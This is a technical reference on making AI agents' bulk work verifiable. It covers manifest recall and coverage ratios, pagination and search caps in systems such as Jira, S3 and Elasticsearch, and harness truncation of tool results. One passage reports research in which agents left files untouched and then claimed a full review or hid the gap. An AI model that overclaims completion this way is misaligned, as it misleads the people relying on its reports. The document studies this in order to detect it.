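# Building an Independent Input Manifest Before an AI Agent Starts Bulk Work

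## What is an input manifest, and why does it matter who builds it?

An input manifest is a written list of the items a bulk task should cover, such as every ticket in a support queue or every file in an archive. In ordinary data processing, someone prepares that list before the job begins. An AI agent can instead search for the items itself and start work on whatever it finds. If the search misses some items, the job looks finished even though those items were never processed.

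Suppose a company asks an agent to categorize every open ticket in its support queue, which holds 1,340. The agent searches for open tickets and gets back 1,000, the most the search can return for one query. It categorizes those and reports "1,000 of 1,000 tickets processed". Every step worked as designed, but the agent never opened the other 340 tickets, about a quarter of the queue, and nothing in the report would lead the company to look for them.

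### The parts of the system

An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function such as "search tickets" or "read file". The model writes a request, software runs it, and the result comes back to the model as text. The software that does this is the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it similarly and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent's list also depends on both, since the harness can drop an item before the model sees it.

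The source system is where the items are stored, such as a mailbox, database, file store or ticket tracker. The agent sees it only through the text its tools return, and only as much of that text as fits in its context window, the limited amount the model can take in at one time. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, the window has to hold every message, every file the agent reads and every command output, and performance degrades as it fills. A long listing of items therefore leaves less room for the work itself.

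Pagination and caps, two features of source systems, come up throughout this report. Pagination means returning a large collection in pages, each of which takes a separate request. GitHub's *About pagination* opens with an example in which a request for a repository's issues (its bug reports and to-do items) returns only 30, although more than 1,600 are open. A program can get the rest by requesting more pages. A cap is a fixed limit on how many results a query or tool returns, however many match, and requesting more pages does not get past it.

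The 1,340-ticket queue is invented, but it uses a real limit. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, caps its search interface at 1,000 results per query and 100 per page, so requesting an eleventh page returns an error. Search results also include a count field with the true number of matches, so the figure 1,340 would have arrived with the first 100 tickets. Whether the agent would have seen it depends on the tool connecting the agent to Zendesk. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that about two in five of the capped lookup tools it sampled from agent toolkits and tool servers give no sign that more records exist. Stating the limit doesn't always help either. In one case in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a model took five calendar events for the whole set even though the tool's description gave five as the maximum.

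### Three sets and three ratios

It helps to separate three sets that the agent's report runs together. The source set, S, contains all the items in the source system that the task should cover at a stated moment. That moment is the cutoff, and a live queue needs one because tickets open and close while the agent works. The manifest, M, is the set of item identifiers on the list. The processed set, P, contains the items that the agent actually worked on. Writing |S| for the number of items in S, and M∩S for the items that M and S have in common, one can define:

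- manifest recall = |M∩S| / |S|, the share of the source set that appears in the manifest;
- processed share = |P∩M| / |M|, the share of the manifest that the agent worked on;
- true coverage = |P∩S| / |S|, the share of the source set that the agent worked on.

In the simplest situation the agent works only on listed items and the list contains only items that belong to the task. P then lies within M, and M within S, so that M∩S is just M, while P∩M and P∩S are both just P. Multiplying manifest recall by processed share gives

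(|M| / |S|) × (|P| / |M|) = |P| / |S|,

which is true coverage. For the ticket queue, manifest recall is 1,000/1,340, or 74.6%, and processed share is 1,000/1,000, or 100%. True coverage is 74.6%.

If the agent processes only 950 of its 1,000 listed tickets, the processed share falls to 95% and true coverage falls to 950/1,340, or 70.9%. The table also includes a case where the agent starts from a full list but still processes only 950 tickets.

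| Listed | Processed | Manifest recall | Processed share | True coverage | Report the agent can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 74.6% | 100% | 74.6% | "1,000 of 1,000" |
| 1,000 | 950 | 74.6% | 95% | 70.9% | "950 of 1,000" |
| 1,340 | 950 | 100% | 70.9% | 70.9% | "950 of 1,340" |

The last two rows describe the same amount of work on the same queue. A manager who reads "950 of 1,340" knows that the job is well short of done, but one who reads "950 of 1,000" would think it was nearly finished. Processed share is the only one of the three ratios that an agent can compute from its own list and log. The other two have |S| in the denominator, which has to come from the source system.

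The product rule fails when the sets do not nest. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 listed tickets had already closed before the cutoff and the agent rightly skips them. Manifest recall is then 950/1,340, or 70.9%, and true coverage is the same because the agent handled every listed ticket that belonged to the task. But the processed share is 95%, so the product is only 67.4%. If instead all 1,000 listed tickets belong to the task, and the agent handles them plus 20 unlisted ones that it finds through links and that also belong, true coverage is 76.1% but the product is 74.6%. The remedy in both cases is to compare identifiers directly instead of multiplying.

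Identifiers also matter because a set can have the right count but the wrong items. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, in which the agent must leave correct password records for five team members. The automatic check on the file counts rows that match a stored username and password, and it passes any file with exactly five such rows. In the audit, a file with five copies of one valid row passed, even though it covered only one of the five users. A milder version of this problem can occur in the ticket queue. Zendesk warns that paging through its search may return duplicates, so 1,000 rows may represent fewer than 1,000 tickets.

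### Manifest gaps and processing gaps

The 950-ticket case contains two kinds of failure. The manifest gap is the 340 tickets that never reached the list, and the processing gap is the 50 tickets that the agent listed but skipped. Anyone with the list and a log of the work can compare them to find the 50 and send the agent back to those tickets. Rerunning the agent on the same list will never reach the 340, and neither will better tools for working through the list. For instance, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read a spreadsheet file and start one worker per row, which helps a lot with skipped rows but not with rows missing from the file.

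Agents often leave files unprocessed even when the job is small enough to finish. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including checking a collection of mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if the agent received even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its report. The best performer, Claude Fable 5, touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs. All the files fit within each model's context window, so lack of room does not explain the gaps. The published rates do not separate files the agent never listed from files it listed but skipped, but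 skipping seems much more likely because the files were in the agent's own workspace, where they were easy to list.

Smyth and colleagues could measure this only because they had their own list of the files and compared it with the record of tool calls. They could not have measured it from the agents' reports alone.

*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with a gap in its manifest. SearchOS uses several agents to fill in a table from web searches, and it tracks the share of cells filled. The task was to list Michael Phelps's medals in individual events at the Olympic Games and the World Aquatics Championships. The system reached 100% coverage with 16 rows, when two of its agents had already submitted reports that implied about 31 eligible events. The coordinating agent noticed the mismatch, looked for missing years and competitions, and sent out further searches,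 after which the table grew to 33 rows and then 35. If 35 was the right total, the table had fewer than half the rows when it first registered as fully covered. That comparison is only indicative, because 35 is the system's own final count and the finished table still scored just 28.2 out of 100 on the benchmark's row-level measure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when the rows are not known in advance, their coverage figure measures only the rows found so far.

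A second number from outside the table rescued that run. The ticket agent had no such number to check its list against, and neither does a later reviewer who receives only that list, whether a person or another model.

### Who writes the list

In conventional bulk processing, the question of who builds the manifest hardly arises. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the term "input manifest" in its data-labeling service for a file in which each line is an entry for one object to label, as described in AWS's *Input manifest files*. Its storage service can also run one operation, such as copying or tagging, on a very large number of objects. According to AWS's *Creating an S3 Batch Operations job*, each request requires a manifest, which the customer can supply, have the storage service generate, or take from an inventory report. But a job reaches the status "Complete" once it has finished with every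 object in the manifest, according to AWS's *Tracking job status and completion reports*, so objects missing from the manifest do not affect the status.

Published agent workflows often leave this step to the agent. GitHub's *BatchOps* is an official pattern for having agents process large numbers of work items, and one of its example prompts is for labeling all of a repository's open issues in small batches. The prompt begins with an instruction to fetch all open issue numbers ("paginate if needed") and ends with one to report the totals processed, failed and skipped. The agent therefore decides whether more pages exist, compiles the list, works through it and reports the numbers a person will use to judge the result. If it stops after the first page, the three totals will still add up to the length of its list, so a person can't tell from them that issues are missing.

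Another BatchOps example can miss issues in large repositories. GitHub recommends splitting jobs of more than 500 items among parallel workers. Each issue number is divided by the number of workers, and the remainder determines which worker takes the issue, so no two workers process the same one. But the prompt tells each worker to list open issues "up to 500" and then keep its own share. In a repository with 1,600 open issues, four workers that receive their listings in the same order would all see the same 500 and divide only those among themselves. Manifest recall would be about 31%, yet every worker could truthfully report that it had finished.

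Anthropic's approach is similar to GitHub's. For large code migrations, its Claude Code guide suggests asking Claude to list the 2,000 Python files that need migrating and save the list to a file, which a script then loops over. With the script, a listed file is unlikely to go unprocessed, but Claude still decides which files are on the list. A careful user could at least compare the list's length with the 2,000 in the prompt.

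In OpenAI's *Bulk document review with the Agents API*, the application instead uses ordinary code to read the folder of invoices and contracts and store a list of the documents before it creates the agent session. The agent still looks at the folder and divides the documents among subagents on its own. When the agent has finished, the application goes through the stored list and opens one report for each document. A missing report stops the program with an error, even if the agent described the batch as complete in its summary.

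An agent-built manifest is a list that comes from the agent's own tool results. An independent manifest comes from the source system by a route that does not depend on the agent's listing, though independence is a matter of degree. The practice described in this reference is to list the items from the source system and save their identifiers before the agent starts, then give the agent that list as its input and measure its work against the same list.

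A list built by code can still be incomplete. In one BatchOps example, code multiplies the run number by 25 and skips that many issues to find where each run starts. GitHub numbers a workflow's first run 1, so the first run skips the 25 oldest issues, and no run returns to the start of the list until the thousandth. GitHub's *DeterministicOps*, a companion pattern, uses fixed commands to collect the data before the agent begins, which is the right order. But its example, which gathers merged pull requests (accepted code changes) for release notes, has a limit of 100. If a release had 130, the agent would start with at least 30 missing.

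## How do paged interfaces and capped searches return only part of a collection?

A list compiled from a paged source system is incomplete if the requests stop too early, if the system returns nothing past a certain number of results, or if it omits some items from every page. Items can also be missed when the collection changes between requests.

### Offsets and cursors

In offset pagination, each request specifies how many items to skip and how many to return. The search engine Elasticsearch supports this method and returns only the top 10 matches by default, according to Elastic's *Paginate search results*. To get 20 matches at a time, a program skips 0, then 20, then 40, and so on. GitHub's search uses page numbers, which have the same effect. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*, a page holds 30 results by default and 100 at most. At 100 per page, page 3 starts after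 the first 200 results.

Offsets are convenient because a program can jump to any page or fetch several at once. *Extending ResourceLink* (Frees, 2025) chooses them for a design that lets language models query large datasets, but notes that cursors prevent inconsistencies when the data changes between requests. Offsets also make more work for the source system. To return results 10,000 to 10,025, it must first find and sort the 10,000 before them. *RFC-61* (Atlassian, 2024), a proposal to redesign search in the company's issue tracker, Jira, cites this extra work as a reason to replace offsets with cursors. Atlassian has since removed offset-based search from Jira Cloud, the version it hosts, according to its *Run JQL search query using Jira Cloud REST API*.

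A cursor is a token that comes with one page of results and that the program sends back to get the next page. Amazon's S3 storage service uses cursors, and AWS's *ListObjectsV2* gives an example with 1,112 objects. The first response lists 1,000 object names, the most that S3 returns at once. It also contains a continuation token and a field, IsTruncated, set to true. The program repeats its request with that token and receives the other 112 names, with IsTruncated set to false. A program that ignores IsTruncated gets only 1,000 of the 1,112 names. Another field, KeyCount, gives the number of names in the current response rather than the total, so it is 1,000 in the first response and 112 in the second.

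Elasticsearch has a similar method, called search_after, in which the program builds the cursor from the last result it received. The program sorts the documents, say by date, and asks for those dated after the last one on the page. But if three documents share a timestamp and the page ends after the second, a request for everything after that timestamp skips the third. Adding a unique identifier as a second sort field, known as a tiebreaker, gives each document its own place in the order. Elastic warns that without a tiebreaker, paged results can miss or duplicate documents.

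### Finding the last page

A partial-result sign is anything in a response that shows more items exist, such as a flag, a cursor or a total, and it varies by system. Atlassian's *Issue search* shows an isLast field in Jira Cloud's response, which also omits the next-page token on the last page. Google Drive likewise omits its token at the end of the file list, according to Google's *Method: files.list*.

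A page with fewer results than requested may not be the last one. Jira Cloud returns 50 issues per page by default and at most 5,000, but it may return fewer when the request asks for many fields, according to Docs.rs' *jira_v3_openapi 1.5.3*, a programming package that reproduces Atlassian's specification. In *Why is /rest/api/3/search/jql only returning 100 issues when using fields*, Bang (2025), a Jira user, reports requesting 5,000 issues with about a dozen fields and receiving 100. The same query returned 411 without the fields. A program that stopped at the first short page would have missed at least 311 issues.

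Google's reference for the older version 2 of the Drive interface warns that partial or empty pages can come before the end of the list. Drive also lowers any requested page size above 1,000 to 1,000 without an error. If a program requests 5,000 files and stops after the first page because it received only 1,000, its list will omit the rest.

Some interfaces give no direct sign that more records remain. Google Cloud's *Pagination and tailing* describes an interface for call-center records that returns 100 records per page and "doesn't explicitly indicate" that there are more. The total is in the response header, which holds technical information separate from the records. The program has to compare that total with its page size to find out whether any records remain, but it can't do so if a tool between it and the interface passes on only the records.

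The table gives the current limits and signs for five widely used systems.

| System | Default page | Largest page | Limit on one query | Signs in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub search | 30 | 100 | 1,000 results, from at most 4,000 repositories | total_count; incomplete_results after a timeout |
| Elasticsearch | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 results when paging by offset | Total, exact only up to 10,000 by default; timed_out |
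| Jira Cloud | 50 | 5,000, or fewer with many fields | None documented | nextPageToken and isLast; no total |
| Google Drive | 100 on shared drives, otherwise the whole list | 1,000 | None documented | nextPageToken; incompleteSearch; no total |
| Amazon S3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None documented | IsTruncated and NextContinuationToken; no total |

### Ordinary programs stop early too

Programmers forget to request further pages often enough that Amazon has an automated check for it. The check, described in AWS's *Missing Pagination*, covers programs written in Go that call a paged Amazon interface without handling the pages. AWS rates the problem as medium severity and warns that it can lead to data loss or inaccurate results.

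Official examples can encourage the mistake. In its guide to Jira Cloud searches, Atlassian says that scripts must use the next-page token, but its sample command requests 10,000 issues at once and has no loop. The documented maximum is 5,000 per request, so in a project with more matching issues than that, the command would return only some of them.

A program that loops through pages can also stop early. In *Jira's /rest/api/3/field/search, response should contain "nextPage" but doesn't*, a developer describes an app that followed the documentation and looked for a link to the next page. Jira left the link out, so the app stopped after the first 50 of 308 custom fields. The same response included the total and had isLast set to false. The app would have caught the error if it had checked either value.

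Small tests rarely expose these problems. Abhiman Labs' *The 100-Row Wall*, a blog post by a practitioner who repairs such integrations, gives the example of Notion, workspace software that returns at most 100 rows per request. A program that reads only the first page retrieves every row of a 40-row test table but only 100 rows, or 2.4%, of a 4,200-row production table, without an error. According to the post, Notion also tends to return recently edited rows first, so rows just created as a test are the most likely to appear.

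The loop that fetches the pages can fail partway through. Notion accepts about three requests per second, and reading 4,200 rows takes 42 requests. If the program treats a "too many requests" error as an empty page, it either skips that page's rows or stops there and misses the remaining rows.

### Caps that further requests cannot pass

Even a loop that pages through results correctly stops when it reaches a search's cap. GitHub describes its search as a way to find one result or perhaps a few, and limits each search to 1,000 results, as Zendesk does. To get the rest, a program has to split the search into narrower ones.

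GitHub also limits each search to at most 4,000 of the repositories that match its filters. This cap is easier to miss because the number of results doesn't show whether the search reached it. Suppose a company with 6,000 repositories wants an agent to replace an outdated function everywhere. A search for the function might return 300 results, well under the 1,000-result limit, yet leave at least 2,000 repositories unsearched.

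In Jira Data Center, the version that customers run on their own servers, a search can report more issues than it will return. Atlassian's *Handling JQL REST API searching exceeding max_result_window in Jira* gives the example of a project with 15,000 issues. A program can see the total and read the issues 100 at a time, but after 10,000 the system returns "an error or empty results". The program can detect an error, but a typical loop that receives an empty page ends normally with only two-thirds of the issues.

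The 10,000 limit in Elasticsearch applies only to paging by offset, and a program can continue past it with search_after. In Jira Data Center, a program can do something similar within a single project by sorting issues by identifier and requesting those above the last one received. Exporting a file instead of paging may not avoid a cap. Atlassian's *Export over 10,000 work items in Jira Cloud* explains that Jira Cloud's own export stops at 10,000 items.

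### Totals that are estimates or lower bounds

A total from the source system can be used to check the length of a list, but some totals are inexact. According to Elastic's *The search API*, Elasticsearch by default counts matches exactly only up to 10,000. Beyond that, it reports 10,000 with the marker "gte", for "greater than or equal to". An exact total has the marker "eq".

This default equals the cap on offset paging, so an incomplete collection can appear complete. Suppose an index holds 25,000 matching documents. A program that pages by offset collects 10,000 of them, which matches the reported total of 10,000, but manifest recall is 40%. The only warning in the total is the three-letter marker, which a program that reads just the number will miss. Requesting an exact count fixes this but slows the search.

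Jira Cloud has removed the total from its search results. Atlassian argued in its 2024 proposal that recounting all the matches for every page slowed down searches on large datasets. A program can request a count separately, but Atlassian describes it as an estimate. Jira's own search screen shows "1000+" for a large result until the user clicks it to calculate the total, according to *Find the Total Number of Work Items in Jira Cloud*. Atlassian's *RFC-127* has since proposed the same change for the lists behind its project boards, removing offsets and totals and adding a last-page flag.

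That tradeoff makes it easier to tell whether a loop has finished but harder to check its result. The last-page flag shows only that the program has read everything this search will return.

### Searches that end before they have looked everywhere

A GitHub search can also exceed its time limit. GitHub then returns the matches found so far and sets `incomplete_results` to true. GitHub notes that the search may still have found every match. The flag doesn't show how many matches are missing, if any.

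Google Drive has a similar flag, incompleteSearch. Google says it can appear when a search covers many drives and Drive could not search all of them, and suggests choosing a narrower collection, such as a single drive. This flag is separate from the next-page token, so a program could follow every token to the end and still have an incomplete list.

Elasticsearch splits its data into parts called shards and searches them separately. If a shard fails or times out, Elasticsearch by default returns whatever the other shards found, according to Elastic. An administrator or a program can make the search return an error instead. An error is better for a manifest, because a missing shard could mean thousands of missing items, and the results from the other shards would look normal.

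### Items missing from every page

Permissions can hide items. If a GitHub search names two repositories and the account can open only one, the results come from that one, with no message about the other. Jira also returns only issues the account can view. Its estimated count has the same restriction, so an agent's list will roughly match a count from its own account even if there is a whole project it can't see. When Atlassian proposed the new search, one developer asked for a count of the issues that access rules had filtered out, or at least a field showing that some were missing. The sample response in Atlassian's current reference has no such field.

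Default settings can also leave out items. If a ticket system lists only open tickets unless the request says otherwise, a program that needs closed or archived tickets will get an incomplete list even if it reads every page. GitHub's code search covers only a repository's default branch, usually the main version of the code, and only files smaller than 384 KB. An agent using it to find every use of a function would miss those in larger files and on other branches.

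A Google Drive file list can include too many files or too few. It includes files in the trash unless the request excludes them, so a manifest can contain files that nobody wants processed. By default, the list covers files that the user owns or that others have shared with the user, and a separate setting determines whether items in shared drives are also included. A company that keeps its contracts in a shared drive would need to check that setting before asking an agent to review "all contracts in Drive".

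If a listing request to Amazon S3 specifies a delimiter such as a slash, S3 groups the objects whose names share everything up to the next slash, as if they were in a folder, and counts each group as one item. In AWS's example, a store holds five photos, four of them with names that begin "photos/". The response contains one photo and one group, KeyCount is 2, and IsTruncated is false. An agent that treated both entries as files would list two files instead of five.

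An interface can also return an item with only part of its contents. Jira Cloud's search returns at most 20 comments per issue, and a program has to request the rest issue by issue. Notion returns at most 25 linked records when a program reads a page directly, so an invoice with 60 line items shows only 25, as Abhiman Labs points out. If the task is to review every comment or line item, a complete list of issues or invoices isn't enough.

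### Recent changes and the search index

Many systems answer searches from an index, a separate copy of the data arranged for fast lookup, and updates take time to reach it. Atlassian warns that recent changes may not immediately appear in Jira Cloud's search results or its estimated count. A ticket opened a moment ago may be missing, and one just closed may still appear as open.

Jira Cloud offers a partial remedy: a program can attach up to 50 issue identifiers to its search, and Jira ensures that the results reflect the latest state of those issues. This is useful when the program has just received a notice about a particular issue. It helps much less with building a manifest, because the program must already know the identifiers. A developer made the same complaint in reply to the 2024 proposal, asking whether apps could no longer rely on consistent search unless they knew the relevant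 issues in advance.

### When the collection changes between pages

Offset pagination can skip an item even if every request succeeds. For example, suppose a program reads a ten-item collection in pages of five. After it reads items 1 to 5, someone deletes item 2. Items 3 to 10 each move up one place, so item 6 is now fifth. The program then asks to skip the first five items and receives items 7 to 10. It never receives item 6, which moved to the first page after the program had read that page.

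If someone instead adds an item at the top after the program has read the first page, every existing item moves down one place. Item 5 becomes sixth, and the program receives it again on the second page.

A deletion and an insertion in the same run can cancel out in the count. The table shows 15 items in pages of five, with N as the new item.

| Change just before the request | Items skipped | Order of the items | Items returned |
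|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Someone deletes item 2 | 5 | 1, then 3 to 15 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Someone adds N at the top | 10 | N, 1, then 3 to 15 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |

The program has received 15 rows, which matches the number of items in the collection both when it started and when it finished. But item 11 appears twice, and item 6 and the new item N are missing. Removing duplicates by identifier would leave 14 rows, which would show that something went wrong but not what is missing.

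A cursor based on the last item received avoids the gap in the ten-item example. The program requests whatever comes after item 5, so the next page starts at item 6 whether or not item 2 still exists. A cursor can still miss items if the sort order depends on something that can change. Suppose a program reads tickets from the most recently updated to the least. If a customer replies to a ticket that the program hasn't reached, the ticket moves to the top of the list, behind the cursor, and the program misses it. Sorting by creation date or by a permanent identifier prevents this.

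A collection can also change while a program pages through it with a cursor. Google says that Drive's tokens typically remain valid for several hours but that results may differ if someone adds or removes files in the meantime. In Elasticsearch, a program can avoid this by first creating a "point in time", which preserves the state of the index, and then reading every page from that state. The source system then enforces the cutoff. For call and chat records, which change constantly, Google Cloud recommends against pagination and suggests repeatedly asking for records updated since the last request.

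The longer a listing takes, the more the collection can change before it finishes. One developer told Atlassian that for customers with over a million issues, paging through the relevant ones took several days.

### When the task changes its own list

So far the changes have come from other people, and in a quiet system they may be rare. An agent that works through a list page by page can cause them itself, on every page. Suppose an inbox holds 200 messages and the agent's job is to archive them all, 50 at a time:

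1. The agent requests the first 50 messages, receives messages 1 to 50 and archives them. The inbox now holds 150.
2. It asks to skip 50. Messages 51 to 100 are now the first 50 in the inbox, so it skips those, receives 101 to 150 and archives them. The inbox now holds 100.
3. It asks to skip 100. Only 100 messages remain, so the page is empty and the agent stops.

The agent has archived 100 messages and left 100 in the inbox. Every response accurately reflected the inbox at that moment, and the empty page correctly marked the end of the list.

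The page size makes no difference here. After the agent has archived some number of messages, it skips that same number of the remaining ones, so once it has archived half, it has none left to fetch. With pages of 10, it would make more requests and still stop at 100. A second run of the original loop would archive 50 more, and a third would archive the rest.

The same thing happens whenever the work removes items from the results of the query that finds them, as when an agent closes tickets from a list of open ones, labels issues from a list of unlabeled ones or moves files out of a folder. Always requesting the first page works if every item leaves the list. But if the agent leaves 50 messages in the inbox, those messages can fill the first page and keep the agent from reaching the rest. An index that lags behind the data can also return messages that the agent has already archived.

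This is the main reason to finish the list before the work starts. If the program first saves all 200 message identifiers, the agent can open each message by its identifier, wherever the message sits in the inbox.

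## How do tools, file readers and context limits shorten a list before the agent uses it?

A list can lose items before it reaches the model, even when the source system returns all of them. The tool has to pass on everything it received, and the harness has to fit the whole result into the model's context window. The list then has to stay available until the agent saves it or hands it to other agents.

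### Tools that drop the partial-result sign

A wrapper, a tool that connects an agent to a source system, often returns only the parts of the response its developer considered useful. A developer who wants short results will keep the records but may discard the surrounding fields, where source systems put totals, flags and cursors.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* surveyed 418 lookup tools from agent toolkits, five agent benchmarks and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A Gemini model read the source code and recorded whether each tool capped its results and whether it indicated that more results existed. Of the toolkit and MCP tools with a cap, 126 did so and 85, or 40%, did not. None of the 82 capped benchmark tools did, so an agent's results on those lookups can't show whether it would notice such an indication.

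For 73 of the 85 tools, the wrapper left out the source system's sign of whether more results remained. One of these tools lists a company's customers in Stripe, a payment service, and drops the has_more flag from Stripe's response. If a company has 450 customers and the tool requests 100, the agent receives 100 customers and no flag, just as it would if the company had exactly 100 customers.

Most of these caps do little harm when an agent is looking for a single record. Of the 85 tools, 79 allow ten records or more, which is usually enough to find one customer but not to list them all. Some of the tools that give no sign of more records accept a page number or cursor, so a cautious agent could check by requesting another page. But 36 of them, counting the benchmark tools, have neither paging nor a limit the agent can raise.

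The labels are fairly reliable. One of the researchers checked 20 tools by hand and agreed with the model on 18. The 40% figure covers only the tools they sampled, so a company's own set could be much better or worse.

### Does MCP mark partial results?

MCP has no standard field for marking a tool's result as partial. Such a field would give developers an obvious place to put that information, and any harness could check it. The survey's researchers pointed out that the June 2025 version lacked one, and the version of July 28, 2026 still does. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool returns its data as unstructured content such as text, structured content, or both. GenMCP, a library with code generated from the protocol's schema, shows five fields in a tool result: unstructured content, structured content, an error flag, extra metadata and resultType.

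In Model Context Protocol, an ordinary result has the resultType "complete" even if it contains only part of a list. The value means that the request succeeded and the result contains the final content, so it is the correct label for a search that returns the first 1,000 of 1,340 tickets. The other standard value, "input_required", means that a tool needs more information before it can finish. Results from older servers don't have the field, and the software that receives them must treat them as "complete" too.

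MCP supports pagination only for its own catalogs. Model Context Protocol (2026) names four operations that use cursors, which list the available tools, prompts, resources (files and other data that a server offers) and resource templates. Calling a tool is not one of them. A harness connected to a ticket system can therefore page through the list of tools in a standard way, but the search tool's author decides how it pages through the tickets.

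A manifest built from MCP's resource list could miss files that a search tool would have found, even if a program follows the list's cursors to the end. Tools can return links to resources, and MCP doesn't guarantee that those resources appear in the list.

A developer can put a total or a has_more flag in the structured content and describe it in an output schema, which defines what the tool returns. The schema is optional and developers choose their own field names, so a harness has no uniform way to check for a partial result. One listing tool in the protocol's examples returns only an array of users, with no field for a total. The text in the same result gives the users' names and email addresses but not their identifiers. If a harness passed only that text to the model, the agent would have no identifiers to put in its manifest.

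### File readers and directory listings

Sometimes the list already exists as a file, such as the index of an archive, and the agent only has to read it. A file reader may limit how much it returns per call, because a large file could fill the context window. Suppose the index has 5,000 lines, one per document, and the reader returns at most 2,000 per call. If the agent reads the first 2,000 lines, saves them as its manifest and starts work, manifest recall is 40%. To get the rest, it must call the reader twice more, starting at lines 2,001 and 4,001.

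The missing rows all come from the end of the file, so the sort order determines which documents the agent never opens. In an index sorted from oldest to newest, the agent would miss the 3,000 most recent documents. Someone who compared the manifest with the first few hundred rows of the index would find no errors.

A limit on lines also behaves differently from a limit on characters. If an exported data file holds all 5,000 records on a single line, a reader that only counts lines would return the whole file. A reader that also limits line length would cut the file partway through a record and return only the records before that point.

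Directory listings can also be cut short, because the file names come back as text and any limit on the length of a tool result applies to them. Some files can be missing before any limit applies. The search program ripgrep, for example, by default skips hidden files and files that a project's ignore list excludes. An agent that uses it to find every configuration file could miss those whose names start with a dot.

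A file reader can end a partial result with a notice such as "lines 1 to 2,000 of 5,000", which gives the agent the total and the place to continue. But if the harness then shortens the result again by cutting off its end, it removes the notice first. The same applies to a total or a cursor that comes after the records.

### Harnesses that cut results at a fixed length

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this kind of cut in their own agent in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*. The agent looks for the causes of faults in computer systems by reading kernel traces, which are detailed records of what the operating system did. If a tool result was longer than 6,000 characters, the harness kept the beginning and deleted the rest. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third.

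The harness did not need to save that space, because the largest prompt in any run used only 5.75% of the model's context window.

The cuts removed some kinds of data almost completely and left others intact. The results were in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The fields always came in the same order, so a cut at a fixed length always removed the later ones. Among the cut results, one list of containers (isolated environments for running programs) reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list reached it in 99.3%.

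Long listings are the most likely to be damaged. When Sehgal and colleagues applied the cut to 864 stored results, it broke half of the process listings but only 1% of the small summaries. The fault was hard to notice, perhaps because the cut damaged only 2.5% of all calls, so testing the agent on a few ordinary calls would probably have shown nothing wrong.

They also applied the cut to a trace from a real system with 21 containers. The full result was 33,370 characters long and held two lists, the first with 118 records and the second with 128. The cut left 30 records from the first list and none from the second. An agent that built a manifest from the shortened result would have 12% of the 246 records.

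### How much of a list different limits let through

To see how common such cuts are, Sehgal and colleagues examined seven packages for building agents. Two shorten tool output by position, whatever it contains. langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents removes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output, so the context window is the only limit. One cuts only the records it keeps for tracing. The last has a shell-command component that cuts output at the end of a line and adds a notice that it has done so.

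Limits elsewhere vary just as widely. Sehgal and colleagues cite a coding harness that allows 24,000 characters per result. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a default limit of 100,000 bytes in deepagents, another agent framework. The paper compares this with a limit of 30,000, chosen to resemble those in AI companies' own harnesses.

The table applies these limits to the 5,000-row index, assuming 40 characters per row and one byte per character. The whole file is then 200,000 characters long.

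| Limit on one result | Rows that reach the model | Manifest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 bytes (deepagents default) | 2,500 | 50% |
| 30,000 bytes (Arjmandi's comparison) | 750 | 15% |
| 24,000 characters (coding harness) | 600 | 12% |
| 20,000 characters, middle removed (smolagents) | About 500 | 10% |
| 6,000 characters (Sehgal and colleagues' agent) | 150 | 3% |
| 500 characters (langchain-core) | 12 | 0.2% |

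Missing rows can be harder to spot when they come from the middle of a list than from the end. The text the model receives still starts with row 1 and ends with row 5,000, so checking the last row would suggest that the list is complete.

Cutting JSON at a fixed length leaves it invalid, so a program that tries to read it will report an error. Sehgal and colleagues replaced their cut with one that follows the data's structure, which keeps every field and leaves the JSON valid. That suits their task, but a list with whole rows removed looks like a normal, shorter list. This kind of cut is safe for a manifest only if the result also includes the number of rows removed.

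To detect a shortened listing afterwards, a harness has to record how long each tool result was before the cut. Arjmandi ran 12 coding tasks with two models to see whether the lower limit would save money, but couldn't tell whether any result had been long enough to reach it, because the logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each one.

### What a cut costs

A cut result doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Sehgal and colleagues tested this in 145 controlled runs. They put one fault at a time back into a repaired harness and kept the model, tools and task the same. The table shows the runs in which the problem came from a process that started partway through the trace. Calls and cuts are medians per run.

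| Harness | Correct answers | Tool calls | Results cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 |
| Cut restored | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 |
| Cut restored, field order reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 |
| Field order reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 |

The agent did just as well with the cut, but it made 28% more tool calls, or 43% more when the researchers also reversed the order of the fields, and ran about twice as many computations.

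Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because it removed the process responsible from every listing the model received. The agent still found the process, which accounted for 14% of the activity in the trace and so appeared near the top of tables the agent computed from other data. The researchers conclude that a cut harms the answer only when the agent has no other way to reach what was cut.

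That conclusion is less reassuring for bulk work. An agent looking for one cause can use several kinds of evidence, and an obvious fault shows up in most of them. A ticket missing from a list usually leaves no trace elsewhere, unless another ticket mentions it. An agent doing bulk work also has no unanswered question to make it keep looking.

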